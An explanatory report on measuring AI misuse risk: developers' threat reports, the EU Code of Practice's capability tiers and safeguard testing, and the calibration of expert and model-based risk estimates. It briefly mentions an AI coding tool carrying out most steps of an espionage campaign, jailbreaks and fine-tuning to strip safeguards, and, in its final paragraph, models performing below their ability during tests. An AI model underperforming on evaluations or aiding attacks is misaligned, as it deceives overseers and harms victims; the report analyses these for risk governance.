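AI companies publish accounts of misuse they have found and stopped. The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and described as the first reported AI-orchestrated one. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, Anthropic found that its programming tool Claude Code had carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation. The case is evidence that serious attackers have adopted AI and can delegate most of the work to it. The 90% figure doesn't show how much AI increased the damage, because skilled people might have completed the same steps more slowly.

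Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up the pattern as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". Cheaper attacks should mean more attackers or more attempts by each. In SaferAI's cyber models, attempts per attacker were never the largest contributor to the increase in risk, and threat reports could help test that result.

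The cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its more capable Fable and Mythos-class models appeared in only one case, which involved illicit distillation, where somebody trains another model on Claude's answers. This may mean that the stronger models have better safeguards, but it could also mean that fewer people had access to them or that Anthropic hasn't yet found the misuse.

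Threat reports can also come too late to serve as a warning. Details of an operation that Anthropic stopped in December 2025 might not have become public until the following September. In nine months, an open-weight model could have caught up with the closed model the attackers used. Anthropic also shares information directly with authorities and other companies where appropriate, which may give them earlier notice.

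### Missing cases and missing totals

A developer sees misuse only on its own service. It can't monitor criminals who run an open-weight model on their own computers, and victims often don't know whether an attacker used AI. If open-weight models improve and criminals switch to them, developers may report less misuse while the harm grows.

Attribution is difficult even when a developer has the attacker's conversations. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic promises to identify those responsible only "where the evidence allows". CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI traced two influence operations to Russia and Iran but didn't name the people ultimately behind them. OpenAI also couldn't confirm everything in the Russian group's internal reports. The group's members had asked ChatGPT to find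 incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

Criminals' own figures are no more reliable. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a romance scam in Indonesia whose operators dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and claimed to make thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI couldn't verify the claim. Even an accurate figure would include money the scammers could have made without AI.

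Threat reports also tend to lack a denominator, the total needed to turn a count into a rate. For example, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic found these accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. If its detectors recognise malware more easily than other misuse, malware will be overrepresented among the bans. Anthropic has since used the findings to improve its detectors, so the number of bans could rise next year even if misuse doesn't.

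In a made-up case, a developer bans 800 accounts in one year and 1,600 in the next. If it caught 20% of offending accounts in the first year and 40% in the second, there were 4,000 such accounts each year. If its total number of users also doubled, the rate of misuse fell by half.

### Correcting thresholds with lagging data

HSE advises companies to set a tolerance for each leading indicator, investigate when the indicator goes outside it, and review the tolerance later. An AI developer could use threat reports for that review. In the earlier example, the developer expected its risk to reach the tolerance at a score of 60%, so it set its threshold at 42%. If investigators then find that models scoring 50% are already causing that much harm, the threshold has to fall to 32%, assuming the same rate of progress and six-month response.

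A period without incidents is much weaker evidence about risk than a few credible incidents. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts only a loose upper limit on that risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, the median expert's yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic was 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% at the lower figure and 86% at the higher one, so a quiet decade would barely help distinguish between the two estimates. A quiet year or two therefore can't justify raising a threshold, although a few credible incidents can justify lowering it.

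Counts of more frequent kinds of misuse help predict a rare disaster only if the two share a cause. A fall in romance scams is a poor guide to biological risk, just as the injury rate at the Texas City refinery was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Blocked requests for help with dangerous viruses would be a closer precursor, though a developer would have to distinguish attackers from students and researchers.

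Hopkins also warns that once an indicator has consequences, managers have an incentive to improve the number instead of safety. He is most suspicious of indicators that count activities. If a company rewards managers for the number of people they train, they can shorten the course and train more people without lying. A developer could similarly increase its number of bans by pursuing trivial offences, or reduce its count of detected misuse by searching less thoroughly.

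Independent testers could estimate the share of offending accounts a developer catches by opening accounts and behaving like criminals. If the developer caught 40 of 100 such accounts, 1,600 bans of real offenders would suggest about 4,000 offending accounts in total. The true number would be higher if real criminals are better than the testers at avoiding detection.

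## Risk modelling and acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to do this. A company that follows it has to model how harm could occur, estimate the risk and decide whether the risk is acceptable under criteria set in advance. Campos and colleagues propose much the same steps, but the Code lets a company express its estimate in words and does not require a numerical risk tolerance.

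### What signing means

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the AI Act and must prove compliance in some other way. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but the European Commission (2025) has said its enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they keep to the Code.

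About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and many of the smaller signatories probably don't provide such a model, so the number of signatories overstates the chapter's reach.

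### From a list of risks to a decision

A signatory has to complete the following steps before it releases a model, and repeat them when something important changes:

1. Identify the systemic risks (Measure 2.1) and develop scenarios for each (2.2).
2. Gather general evidence about the risks (3.1) and evaluate the model (3.2).
3. Model how each risk could lead to harm (3.3).
4. Estimate the probability and severity of that harm (3.4).
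5. Apply the acceptance criteria, with a safety margin (4.1).
6. Proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and otherwise add safeguards and start again (4.2).

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure.

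The general evidence can include incident records, forecasts and expert interviews. The evaluations can include benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. They must have "external validity", meaning that their results are a good enough proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. The Code suggests that a company could show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. This documentation would describe part of the inference gap without measuring it, and would leave out the other part, which is what attackers would do with the model.

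The Code defines systemic risk modelling as a structured process for working out the pathways by which a risk could materialise. The process doesn't have to include numbers, so a signatory could satisfy Measure 3.3 with what SaferAI's researchers would call a detailed risk scenario, without anything like their Bayesian networks.

Risk tiers are predefined levels that each correspond to a certain amount of systemic risk. Acceptance determination is the decision on whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The company has to explain how it will use its tiers to make this decision and why this ensures that the risks are acceptable.

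The safety margin allows for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the assessment underestimated the risk, or that the safeguards fail. Suppose a company concludes that its cyber risk would become unacceptable at a benchmark score of 60%. If it thinks that attackers with better tools could get eight more points out of the model than its testers did, and that updates could add six more before the next assessment, it should act at 46%. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't set a minimum, so a company that assumed smaller errors could act much later.

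### Numbers, words or capabilities

Measure 3.4 of the Code requires risk estimates to cover both probability and severity, but they can be quantitative, qualitative or something in between. One of its examples is a matrix with the entry "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". Another uses percentage ranges for probability and ranges in euros for damage.

The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and defined in terms of model capabilities. A company may add other measures, including risk estimates, but can't use them instead of capabilities for any of the four specified risks. A limit such as "1% per year for $500 million in damage" would not be enough on its own, whereas a capability threshold would meet the requirement for a tier without such a limit. The Code doesn't define "measurable", so it is unclear whether a tier needs a numerical score or only a description that a competent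 tester could apply.

The final text of the Code requires signatories to define at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, but they may consider a model in that tier acceptable if it has the right safeguards. Summaries can make the Code sound stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes Measure 4.1 as requiring measurable thresholds for "acceptable systemic risk", which sounds like a risk tolerance. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says that companies will have to decide in advance which levels of capability would be unacceptable. AI Frontiers is right that the Code goes beyond the usual company practice of comparing test results with capability thresholds, because signatories also have to estimate the risk.

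The case that the Code requires numerical risk estimates is weak, because it expressly allows qualitative ones. But the same measure requires companies to use "at least state-of-the-art" methods for risk modelling and estimation, and the glossary places the state of the art beyond accepted best practice. Since SaferAI has published numerical models of nine kinds of cyberattack, a regulator could ask why a signatory's cyber estimate is only qualitative. A signatory that relies on a state-of-the-art method must also keep a justification for choosing it, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the AI models covered by the Code, can ask to see it.

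Experts who met at Oxford in 2025 favoured quantifying risk where feasible. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reports that quantitative tiers clarify how dangerous capabilities relate to expected harm, and that companies should use systematic qualitative modelling where quantification is not feasible. Loss of control may well be such a case, since SaferAI's modellers now approach it largely qualitatively.

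### What the drafts required

Earlier drafts of the Code were closer to key risk indicators than the final text is. The first draft, from November 2024, had companies match capabilities and other sources of risk to "systemic risk indicators", according to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The table compares the final text with the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

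| | Second draft | Third draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the tiers | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm or other terms | Capabilities, harmful outcomes, expected harm, numerical risk estimates or other listed terms | Capabilities, with risk estimates and other measures optional |
| Tier that companies must define | One at which the risk is unacceptable | One at which the risk is unacceptable | One that the model hasn't reached |
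| Form of the risk estimate | Numbers or words | Numbers where possible and appropriate | Numbers or words |
| Use of the estimate | Compare it with the tiers | Make it comparable with the acceptance criteria | Take it into account |
| Numerical indicators | Describe changes expected before a model reaches a tier | Use best efforts to state estimates as "systemic risk indicators" | No specific requirement |

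The second draft also called for tiers on a fixed scale, comparable between companies where possible. The drafters dropped this from the third draft because it contradicted the freedom to define tiers in different ways. They also narrowed the required forecasts from tiers in general to dangerous capabilities, after stakeholders objected that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. The same objection may explain why the final version requires tiers to be defined in terms of capabilities.

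The most important requirement dropped from the third draft is that risk estimates be comparable with the acceptance criteria. Under the final version, a company could estimate a 2% yearly chance of €1 billion in damage when its only tier describes hacking skills. It would have to consider the estimate, but the tier would not show whether 2% was too high, so only the company's written justification would connect the two.

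### Where the indicator scheme fits and where it fails

When a company compares an evaluation result with a capability tier, the result is a key risk indicator (KRI) and the tier is its threshold. The definition of a tier includes a corresponding level of risk, but the Code doesn't require the company to state that level or to derive the tier from its risk model. The company could choose a tier because the capability sounds alarming and justify it afterwards.

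Key control indicators (KCIs) have a weaker counterpart in the Code. For each tier, the company needs to give only a "high-level description" of the safeguards it would have to put in place. It must also test how well its safeguards work, including against jailbreaks and further training designed to remove them, but no measure sets how effective they must be.

The Code's information security requirements come closer to a KCI threshold. Measure 6.1 requires a "Security Goal" that names the attackers a company intends to keep out. These must include insiders, as well as groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The ransomware gangs that SaferAI describes have similar resources. A company has to include state hackers only if it expects them to be a threat, and it doesn't have to estimate how often any of these attackers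 would succeed.

The Code uses acceptance criteria in place of a risk tolerance. In the condition R(k, c) ≤ T, it requires some estimate of R but no value for T. It also requires both the overall systemic risk and each separate risk to be acceptable. A company could add up risks estimated in deaths or euros, with some allowance for overlap, but it has no comparable way to add a cyber tier to a biology tier. The requirement also covers only the risks from one company's model, so ten signatories could each find their own risk acceptable while the total was too high.

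The reporting rules contain something closer to paired thresholds. Under Measure 7.3, a company has to compare the risk when its safeguards are in place, roughly R(k, c), with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities, roughly R(k, 0). If a company reported a risk of 5% a year without safeguards and 1% with them, the AI Office could ask for evidence that the safeguards remove four-fifths of the risk. Labels such as "high" and "moderate" wouldn't allow this, because they don't show how much the safeguards are supposed to reduce the risk.

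The scheme also needs enough time between a warning and the harm, and the Code helps by requiring forecasts. For each risk with tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state its assumptions. The AI Office could later compare these forecasts with what happened.

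### A model that crosses a cyber tier

Suppose a signatory has three risk tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches the first if it can exploit known software flaws, the second if it can break into an undefended company network in at least half its attempts, and the third if it can do so while security staff are responding. During training, an automated test suggests that a new model has reached the second tier.

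The company's risk management framework must already specify which safeguards the second tier requires. The company has to confirm the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The Office should therefore know the tiers before the model is released.

The company then does a full assessment. Its testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the attackers in its scenarios would. They also need enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as a typical example. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is exempt or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The company models the possible attacks and estimates the risk with and without its safeguards.

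A company may still release a model that crosses the tier if it decides that the safeguards make the risk acceptable with an adequate margin. Otherwise, it can't continue developing, selling or using the model until it has made the risk acceptable. It may have to restrict access or withdraw a model already on the market. After adding safeguards, it has to identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

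If the model had reached the third tier, the company would also need to define a fourth, because the tiers must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. OpenAI, a signatory, may have to do this for GPT-6 Astra, which has reached Critical, the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI would have to add a level above Critical to meet Measure 4.1, unless it has given the AI Office a different scale.

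The company records its decision in a Model Report, where it must justify why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins and say what foreseeable conditions would undermine the justification. The report must also contain the risk estimates, all relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For the cyber tier, an inspector could use these samples to check whether the model really broke into the network or exploited a mistake in the test.

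The company doesn't have to give the AI Office the report until the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided that it sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The Office doesn't have the kind of advance veto over releases that Koessler and colleagues suggested.

After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days. These evaluators could test whether the company placed the model in the right tier. The public gets just summaries, which the company must publish only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess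 or reduce systemic risks.

For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the Model Report every six months, and sooner if new evidence undermines the report's reasoning. It also has to report serious incidents within two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. The AI Office could use these incident reports as lagging indicators to correct the tiers.

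### Exemptions based on other models

A company can skip the independent evaluations and public summaries for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different scenario for the new model.

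This could let risk rise gradually. Once a company has done its own assessment of the exempt model and sent the AI Office a report, it can apparently use that model as the reference for the next one. If each release scored two points higher than the last on a hacking benchmark, the tenth would score 20 points above the original reference model, possibly without any independent evaluation. The Code calls for a wide margin for uncertainty in these comparisons, but keeping the original model as the reference would be a stronger safeguard.

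The security requirements don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is reasonable, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a downloadable one. Under this exemption, the requirements can lapse within months for a model that was once the best in the world. The comparison should cover dangerous skills separately, since a model could be worse than an open-weight model overall but better at designing pathogens.

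### Enforcement and practice by late 2026

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

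The AI Office could learn more from an information request than from the Model Report. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release, and must also keep track of the main decisions in their risk assessments. The Office could use these records to check whether a signatory set a tier before or after it knew the model's score, which outsiders usually can't do.

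METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a template that companies can use to write a safety framework, with sample wording based mainly on the Code. A later version marks which parts derive from the Code or the AI Act. With a template, a company can make sure that its framework covers every required subject, but it still has to work out where its tiers should be.

Anthropic's published policy seems to fall short of the Code in two respects. First, the Code requires measurable tiers, but Anthropic's thresholds are still mostly described in words. Second, Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but Measure 4.2 commits it, as a signatory, not to proceed if it finds the risks unacceptable, with no exception for when competitors carry on. Anthropic may have given the AI Office a more detailed framework than the one it publishes. Anthropic also sets its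 own acceptance criteria, so the Measure 4.2 commitment would bind it only if the Office were willing to challenge lax criteria.

US state laws require less analysis than the EU Code but more public disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It defines such a risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers don't have to estimate the probability of such an incident or stop when a model crosses a threshold, but the state can seek penalties if they don't follow their own frameworks. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release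 of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Neither law sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, so developers in both states, as in the EU, decide what probability is acceptable.

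## How well calibrated the indicators are

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and if about nine in ten of her 90% confidence ranges contain the true value. A developer that compares its estimated risk with a tolerance needs well-calibrated estimates. If it estimates the chance of a disaster at 1% a year when the chance is really 5%, it will exceed a 1% tolerance while believing that it complies.

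### Calibration, ranking, agreement and consistency

An indicator can rank AI models perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose three models create yearly risks of 1%, 2% and 4%, and a developer estimates them at 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.4%. The estimates have the right order and ratios, so they would help the developer decide which model needs attention first. But under a limit of 1%, the developer would release all three models, including the two that exceed it. Another developer might give every model the average risk of about 2.3%. Its estimates would be calibrated on average but useless for telling the models apart.

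Most tests of AI risk indicators so far have checked whether experts agree with one another and whether their estimates are consistent, but estimates can meet both conditions and still be wrong.

| Property | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Correct ranking | Whether language models can rank test tasks by difficulty, but not whether higher risk estimates go with more real harm |
| Agreement | Human experts against one another, and simulated experts against humans |
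| Internal consistency | Whether estimates change in the expected direction when the scenario changes |
| Calibration | Simulated experts' ranges for benchmark scores, and forecasts of one biology trial, but not estimates of yearly harm |

SaferAI ran four checks on its simulated experts before using them widely, and Murray and colleagues summarise the results in their methodology. The language model could roughly predict how long human teams had needed for Cybench tasks from the task descriptions alone. Its risk estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks, and they changed sensibly when the researchers made the attackers more capable or the defenders stronger. They also resembled the estimates of one of the two human groups in the pilot study. Only the first check compared the language model's answers with known facts, and those were solving times for puzzles rather than data on crime.

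To improve calibration, the prompt for the simulated experts includes the sentence "Historically you have been overconfident" and an explanation that an event with a 20% chance should occur two times out of ten. An instruction like this can widen the language model's ranges, but determining how wide they should be requires comparing earlier answers with outcomes. When Lorenz and Fritz did this for benchmark scores, the simulated experts' ranges were often too narrow.

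The only relevant test of human forecasts is the trial with biology novices, where the AI group's success rate was about a fifth of the median forecast. That trial tested one link in one kind of scenario. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their cyber report that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score with a change in any factor of the risk model.

### Why a direct test is difficult

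When disasters are rare, testing a risk estimate by counting them takes too long. If the true chance of a disaster is 1% a year, the chance of n years in a row without one is 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. A developer would therefore need about 300 years without a disaster to show, at 95% confidence, that the yearly chance is below 1%, and almost 3,000 years to show that it is below 0.1%. The risk would also have to stay the same throughout, but AI models change every few months.

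A disaster could reveal within a few years that an estimate was much too low. If the yearly chance really were 1%, a disaster would have only a 4.9% chance of happening within the first five years, so one in that period would be fairly strong evidence of an underestimate. But years without a disaster can't confirm a low estimate within anyone's career.

Other industries gather evidence faster by pooling experience. A hundred similar reactors running for three years provide 300 reactor-years of experience. AI developers could try to pool "model-years" in the same way, but their models differ in ability and safeguards, and one criminal group can use several of them. A year without incidents at ten developers would count as ten separate pieces of evidence only if the developers' risks were similar and independent.

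For frequent crimes such as ransomware, the difficulty is that errors multiply. If each of the four factors in a misuse model is twice its true value, the total is 16 (2<sup>4</sup>) times too high. Errors in different directions partly cancel out. If each factor were equally likely to be double or half its true value, independently of the others, the total would be exactly right 37.5% of the time and 16 times too high or too low only 12.5% of the time. A 16-fold error becomes much more likely when one mistaken belief, for instance about how useful AI is to criminals, affects all four factors.

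Wide ranges make the test harder still. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the cyber report's simulated experts produced these estimates of expected yearly damage:

| AI available to attackers | Most likely value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve both benchmarks | $196 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

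Yearly damage of $500 million would fit both rows, so even a perfect record of losses might not show whether the benchmark scores had made any difference. The ranges could be well calibrated and still be of little help to a developer with a limit of $200 million, because that limit falls well inside both ranges.

The nine cyber scenarios together could provide a better test. If all the 90% ranges were calibrated and their errors independent, there would be less than a 1% chance that fewer than six of the nine contained the true value, so nine good measurements could reveal gross overconfidence. But police and insurers don't record losses by SaferAI's scenarios. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the same language model produced most of the estimates.

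### What the reviewer test can show

The most direct check of the baseline is the experiment in which a cybersecurity expert questioned all three of the probabilities that Murray and colleagues had falsified. The false values didn't all point the same way:

| Step of the attack | Original | Falsified |
|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 90% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 25% |

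Together, the changes would have lowered the attack's overall chance of technical success from 6.4% to 3.9%, but the two increases alone would have raised it to 14%. A reviewer who looked only at the total might have missed the problem, so asking him about each step was sensible.

The published log covers only his comments on the three false values. Judging how impressive the result is also requires his comments on the other nine. If he objected to three of the twelve values at random, he would pick exactly the false ones once in 220 tries. If he objected to nine at random, he would include all three false ones 38% of the time.

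Nobody knows the true figures, so even a perfect score would show only that the reviewer could spot values far from the researchers' own. Murray and colleagues also worry about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. A reviewer who receives a finished model may correct its oddest values and accept the rest. Having several experts build separate models would avoid this but cost more.

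### A comparison with recorded ransoms

Murray and colleagues also compared their ransomware baseline with recorded payments. Their figures imply that ten groups of ten people collect roughly $20 million a year in ransoms. They assumed that about 3,000 people worldwide carry out such attacks and earn similar amounts, which gives a total of about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

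This apparently good agreement depends on a doubtful assumption about the size of a ransom. In the scenario, criminals seek about $100,000, but the calculation uses an average payment of $550,000. Murray and colleagues got the higher figure by taking a survey's average payment of $106,000, treating it as a median, and multiplying it by about five, the ratio of mean to median in an earlier survey. With $100,000 instead, the same calculation gives a worldwide total of about $115 million, a seventh of the recorded amount.

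The comparison also tests only the product of several estimates. Half as many groups making twice as many attempts would give the same total. The comparison can still catch gross errors, since a result of $60 billion would have shown that something was wrong. But it covers only the baseline, so it can't show whether the estimated effect of AI is right.

### Registering predictions before a trial

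Murray and colleagues also plan to check their estimates by publishing predictions before cyber uplift trials begin. Publishing first prevents them from adjusting the predictions, or reinterpreting the trials, once they know the results. They expect uplift trials to provide the least noisy ground truth available.

A trial has to be large to test a numerical prediction, though. In the pilot study, the baseline chance of developing and deploying working malware was 25%. Suppose a risk model predicts 40% with AI, and researchers randomly assign 200 teams, half to work with AI and half without. Even if the results match the prediction exactly, the 95% range for the effect would run from about 2 to 28 percentage points. The researchers would have evidence that AI helps, but they couldn't tell whether the effect was modest or almost twice as large as predicted. Narrowing the range to plus or minus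 five points would take about 660 teams in each group.

A series of smaller trials on different steps would be more practical. Researchers could register the experts' predicted range for each trial and count how many results fall inside, allowing for noise in each trial. This would test the experts' calibration directly, but it wouldn't test estimates of how many criminals would use the AI model. The cyber report also points out that nobody can run a realistic trial with a leading state's spies, so good predictions about volunteers and malware would justify only a little more trust in estimates of espionage.

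### The ransomware prediction

According to the methodology paper, one of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in double-extortion attacks per group once AI models saturate BountyBench. In these attacks, criminals both encrypt the victim's data and threaten to publish it. Murray and colleagues expected the rise to be large enough for companies that track cyberthreats to notice.

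The first difficulty is deciding when the prediction's condition has been met. *BountyBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that with up to three attempts at each task, the best AI agents fixed 90% of the flaws and exploited 67.5%, but detected only 12.5%. SaferAI's risk models use the detection tasks, so the high score for fixing flaws didn't mean that the benchmark was nearly saturated.

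Newer models are probably much better at detection, but the leading public results don't establish when any of them reached saturation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench*, a database page, covers ten agents and 24 items but has results for only 28% of the possible combinations. It also describes three versions of the detection task, two of which give hints about the flaw. An agent that needed a hint wouldn't necessarily have the ability the experts considered. The top score on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), another test of finding and fixing security flaws, was 80.36% in late 2026. That suggests strong progress, but CyberBench has different tasks, so its scores can't substitute for BountyBench results.

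Based on the published numbers, the predicted rise also looks harder to detect than the methodology paper implies. In the scenario with small companies, the baseline is 200 attempts per group per year. The simulated experts' most likely value rises to about 215 with the best AI of October 2025 and about 250 at saturation, 25% above the baseline. The 90% range at saturation is 72 to 712, which includes no change and even a moderate fall.

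Ordinary changes in crime could easily hide a 25% rise. The security company Sophos, which surveys ransomware victims, put the average cost of recovery at $1.82 million in 2023, about $2.8 million in 2024 and $1.53 million in 2025. These figures measure costs rather than attempts, but they show how unstable the business is. Criminals also change their methods. The cyber report notes that the gang Cl0p increasingly steals data without encrypting it. If other gangs did the same, double extortion could decline while AI-assisted attacks increased.

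Testing the prediction requires dividing the number of ransomware attempts in 2026, including failed ones, by the number of active groups. A count of victims wouldn't be enough, because it could double if there were twice as many groups, each as active as before, or if the same groups succeeded more often. Large companies such as Google and Microsoft may see enough attacks to estimate attempts per group, but they would have to recognise which attempts came from the same group.

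The prediction therefore can't be judged yet. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute, because AI models, defences and criminal methods all change at once. Murray and colleagues suggest recording the abilities of the best closed and open-weight models at each date, since criminals can use the two in different ways. It would also help if SaferAI stated in advance which scores count as saturation, which data will measure attempts and what result would count as a failure, because without those details it could explain away almost any outcome.

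### How nuclear risk estimates compare with accidents

Nuclear power provides the best-known comparison between calculated risks and disasters. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Three years later, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In March 1979, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

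Power reactors worldwide have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of one in 20,000 would imply about one meltdown. Three major accidents have caused severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives five meltdowns, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Including smaller partial meltdowns at early plants would raise the rate further.

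The record suggests that the estimate was several times too low, but it doesn't prove it. If the true rate were one in 20,000, the chance of three or more accidents in this period would be about 8%, so a factor of three is still open to dispute after seventy years of nuclear power. The comparison is also a little unfair, because Rasmussen's team studied two American reactor designs and Chernobyl's was very different.

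The study was better at identifying sources of risk. It listed small coolant leaks and operator errors among the important ones, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. This supports the view that a risk model can be useful for setting priorities even when its totals are unreliable. Fukushima shows the danger of treating failures as independent, because a single tsunami disabled the backup power of several reactors at once.

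The lessons from nuclear power apply only partly to AI, and most of the differences make AI risks harder to estimate. Nuclear analysts had test data on pumps and valves, and plant designs change slowly. AI analysts have to estimate the choices of criminals, who adapt, and the effects of models that may not exist yet. If the nuclear estimates were off by a factor of three to five, expecting AI estimates to be more accurate would be optimistic. AI analysts do have an advantage with common cyberattacks, which happen often enough to check estimates within years. Engineered epidemics and the largest computer worms are too rare for that.

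### How accurate experts are

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a way to measure experts' calibration before relying on them. In his "classical model", experts answer the questions of interest along with "seed" questions from their field, whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn. An expert gets more weight if her ranges are both statistically accurate and narrow.

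An expert who gives 90% ranges for ten seed questions should miss about one answer. If she misses four or more, either she was unlucky or her ranges are too narrow. A calibrated expert would miss that many only 1.3% of the time.

Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in which 227 of the 320 experts (71%) failed a calibration test, meaning that a calibrated expert would have had less than a 5% chance of scoring as badly. Most panels had at least one member who passed, and giving more weight to the better performers usually improved the combined answers. If SaferAI's nine ransomware experts were typical, only two or three would pass.

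Murray and colleagues gave their experts simple calibration exercises, but their simulation draws on every expert equally often. They could instead give more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers can be checked. Examples include how many victims a ransomware gang will list next quarter, or what share of a security company's clients will detect an intrusion within a day. However, someone who knows current ransomware statistics well may have no special insight into what criminals would do with a much better AI model. Adding seed questions about recent uplift trials could bring the test closer to the real task.

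The IDEA procedure, which SaferAI uses, has also been tested outside AI. In 2018, Victoria Hemming and colleagues asked 76 participants in eight groups to predict 14 future events and measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates almost always outperformed those of individuals, and discussion improved them further. This is a reason to use a panel rather than a single expert and to let its members discuss their estimates.

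The participants predicted things that scientists would soon measure, in a system with years of data, so their improvement isn't evidence that a panel's estimates of AI risk are calibrated. A group can also become more accurate and still be far off. In the AI pilot study by Murray and colleagues, discussion widened the gap between the two groups on one task, so at least one group's estimates must have been far from correct.

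### Errors in the score itself

A risk estimate can also be wrong because the evaluation score is wrong. Weak elicitation, in which testers use poor tools or give the model too few attempts, makes a model look less capable than it would be in the hands of a determined attacker. Contamination, in which a model has seen test material during training, makes it look more capable than it is. Faulty test items can lower or raise the score, for example when an automatic grader rejects a correct solution or accepts a trick. Models may also perform below their ability during tests.

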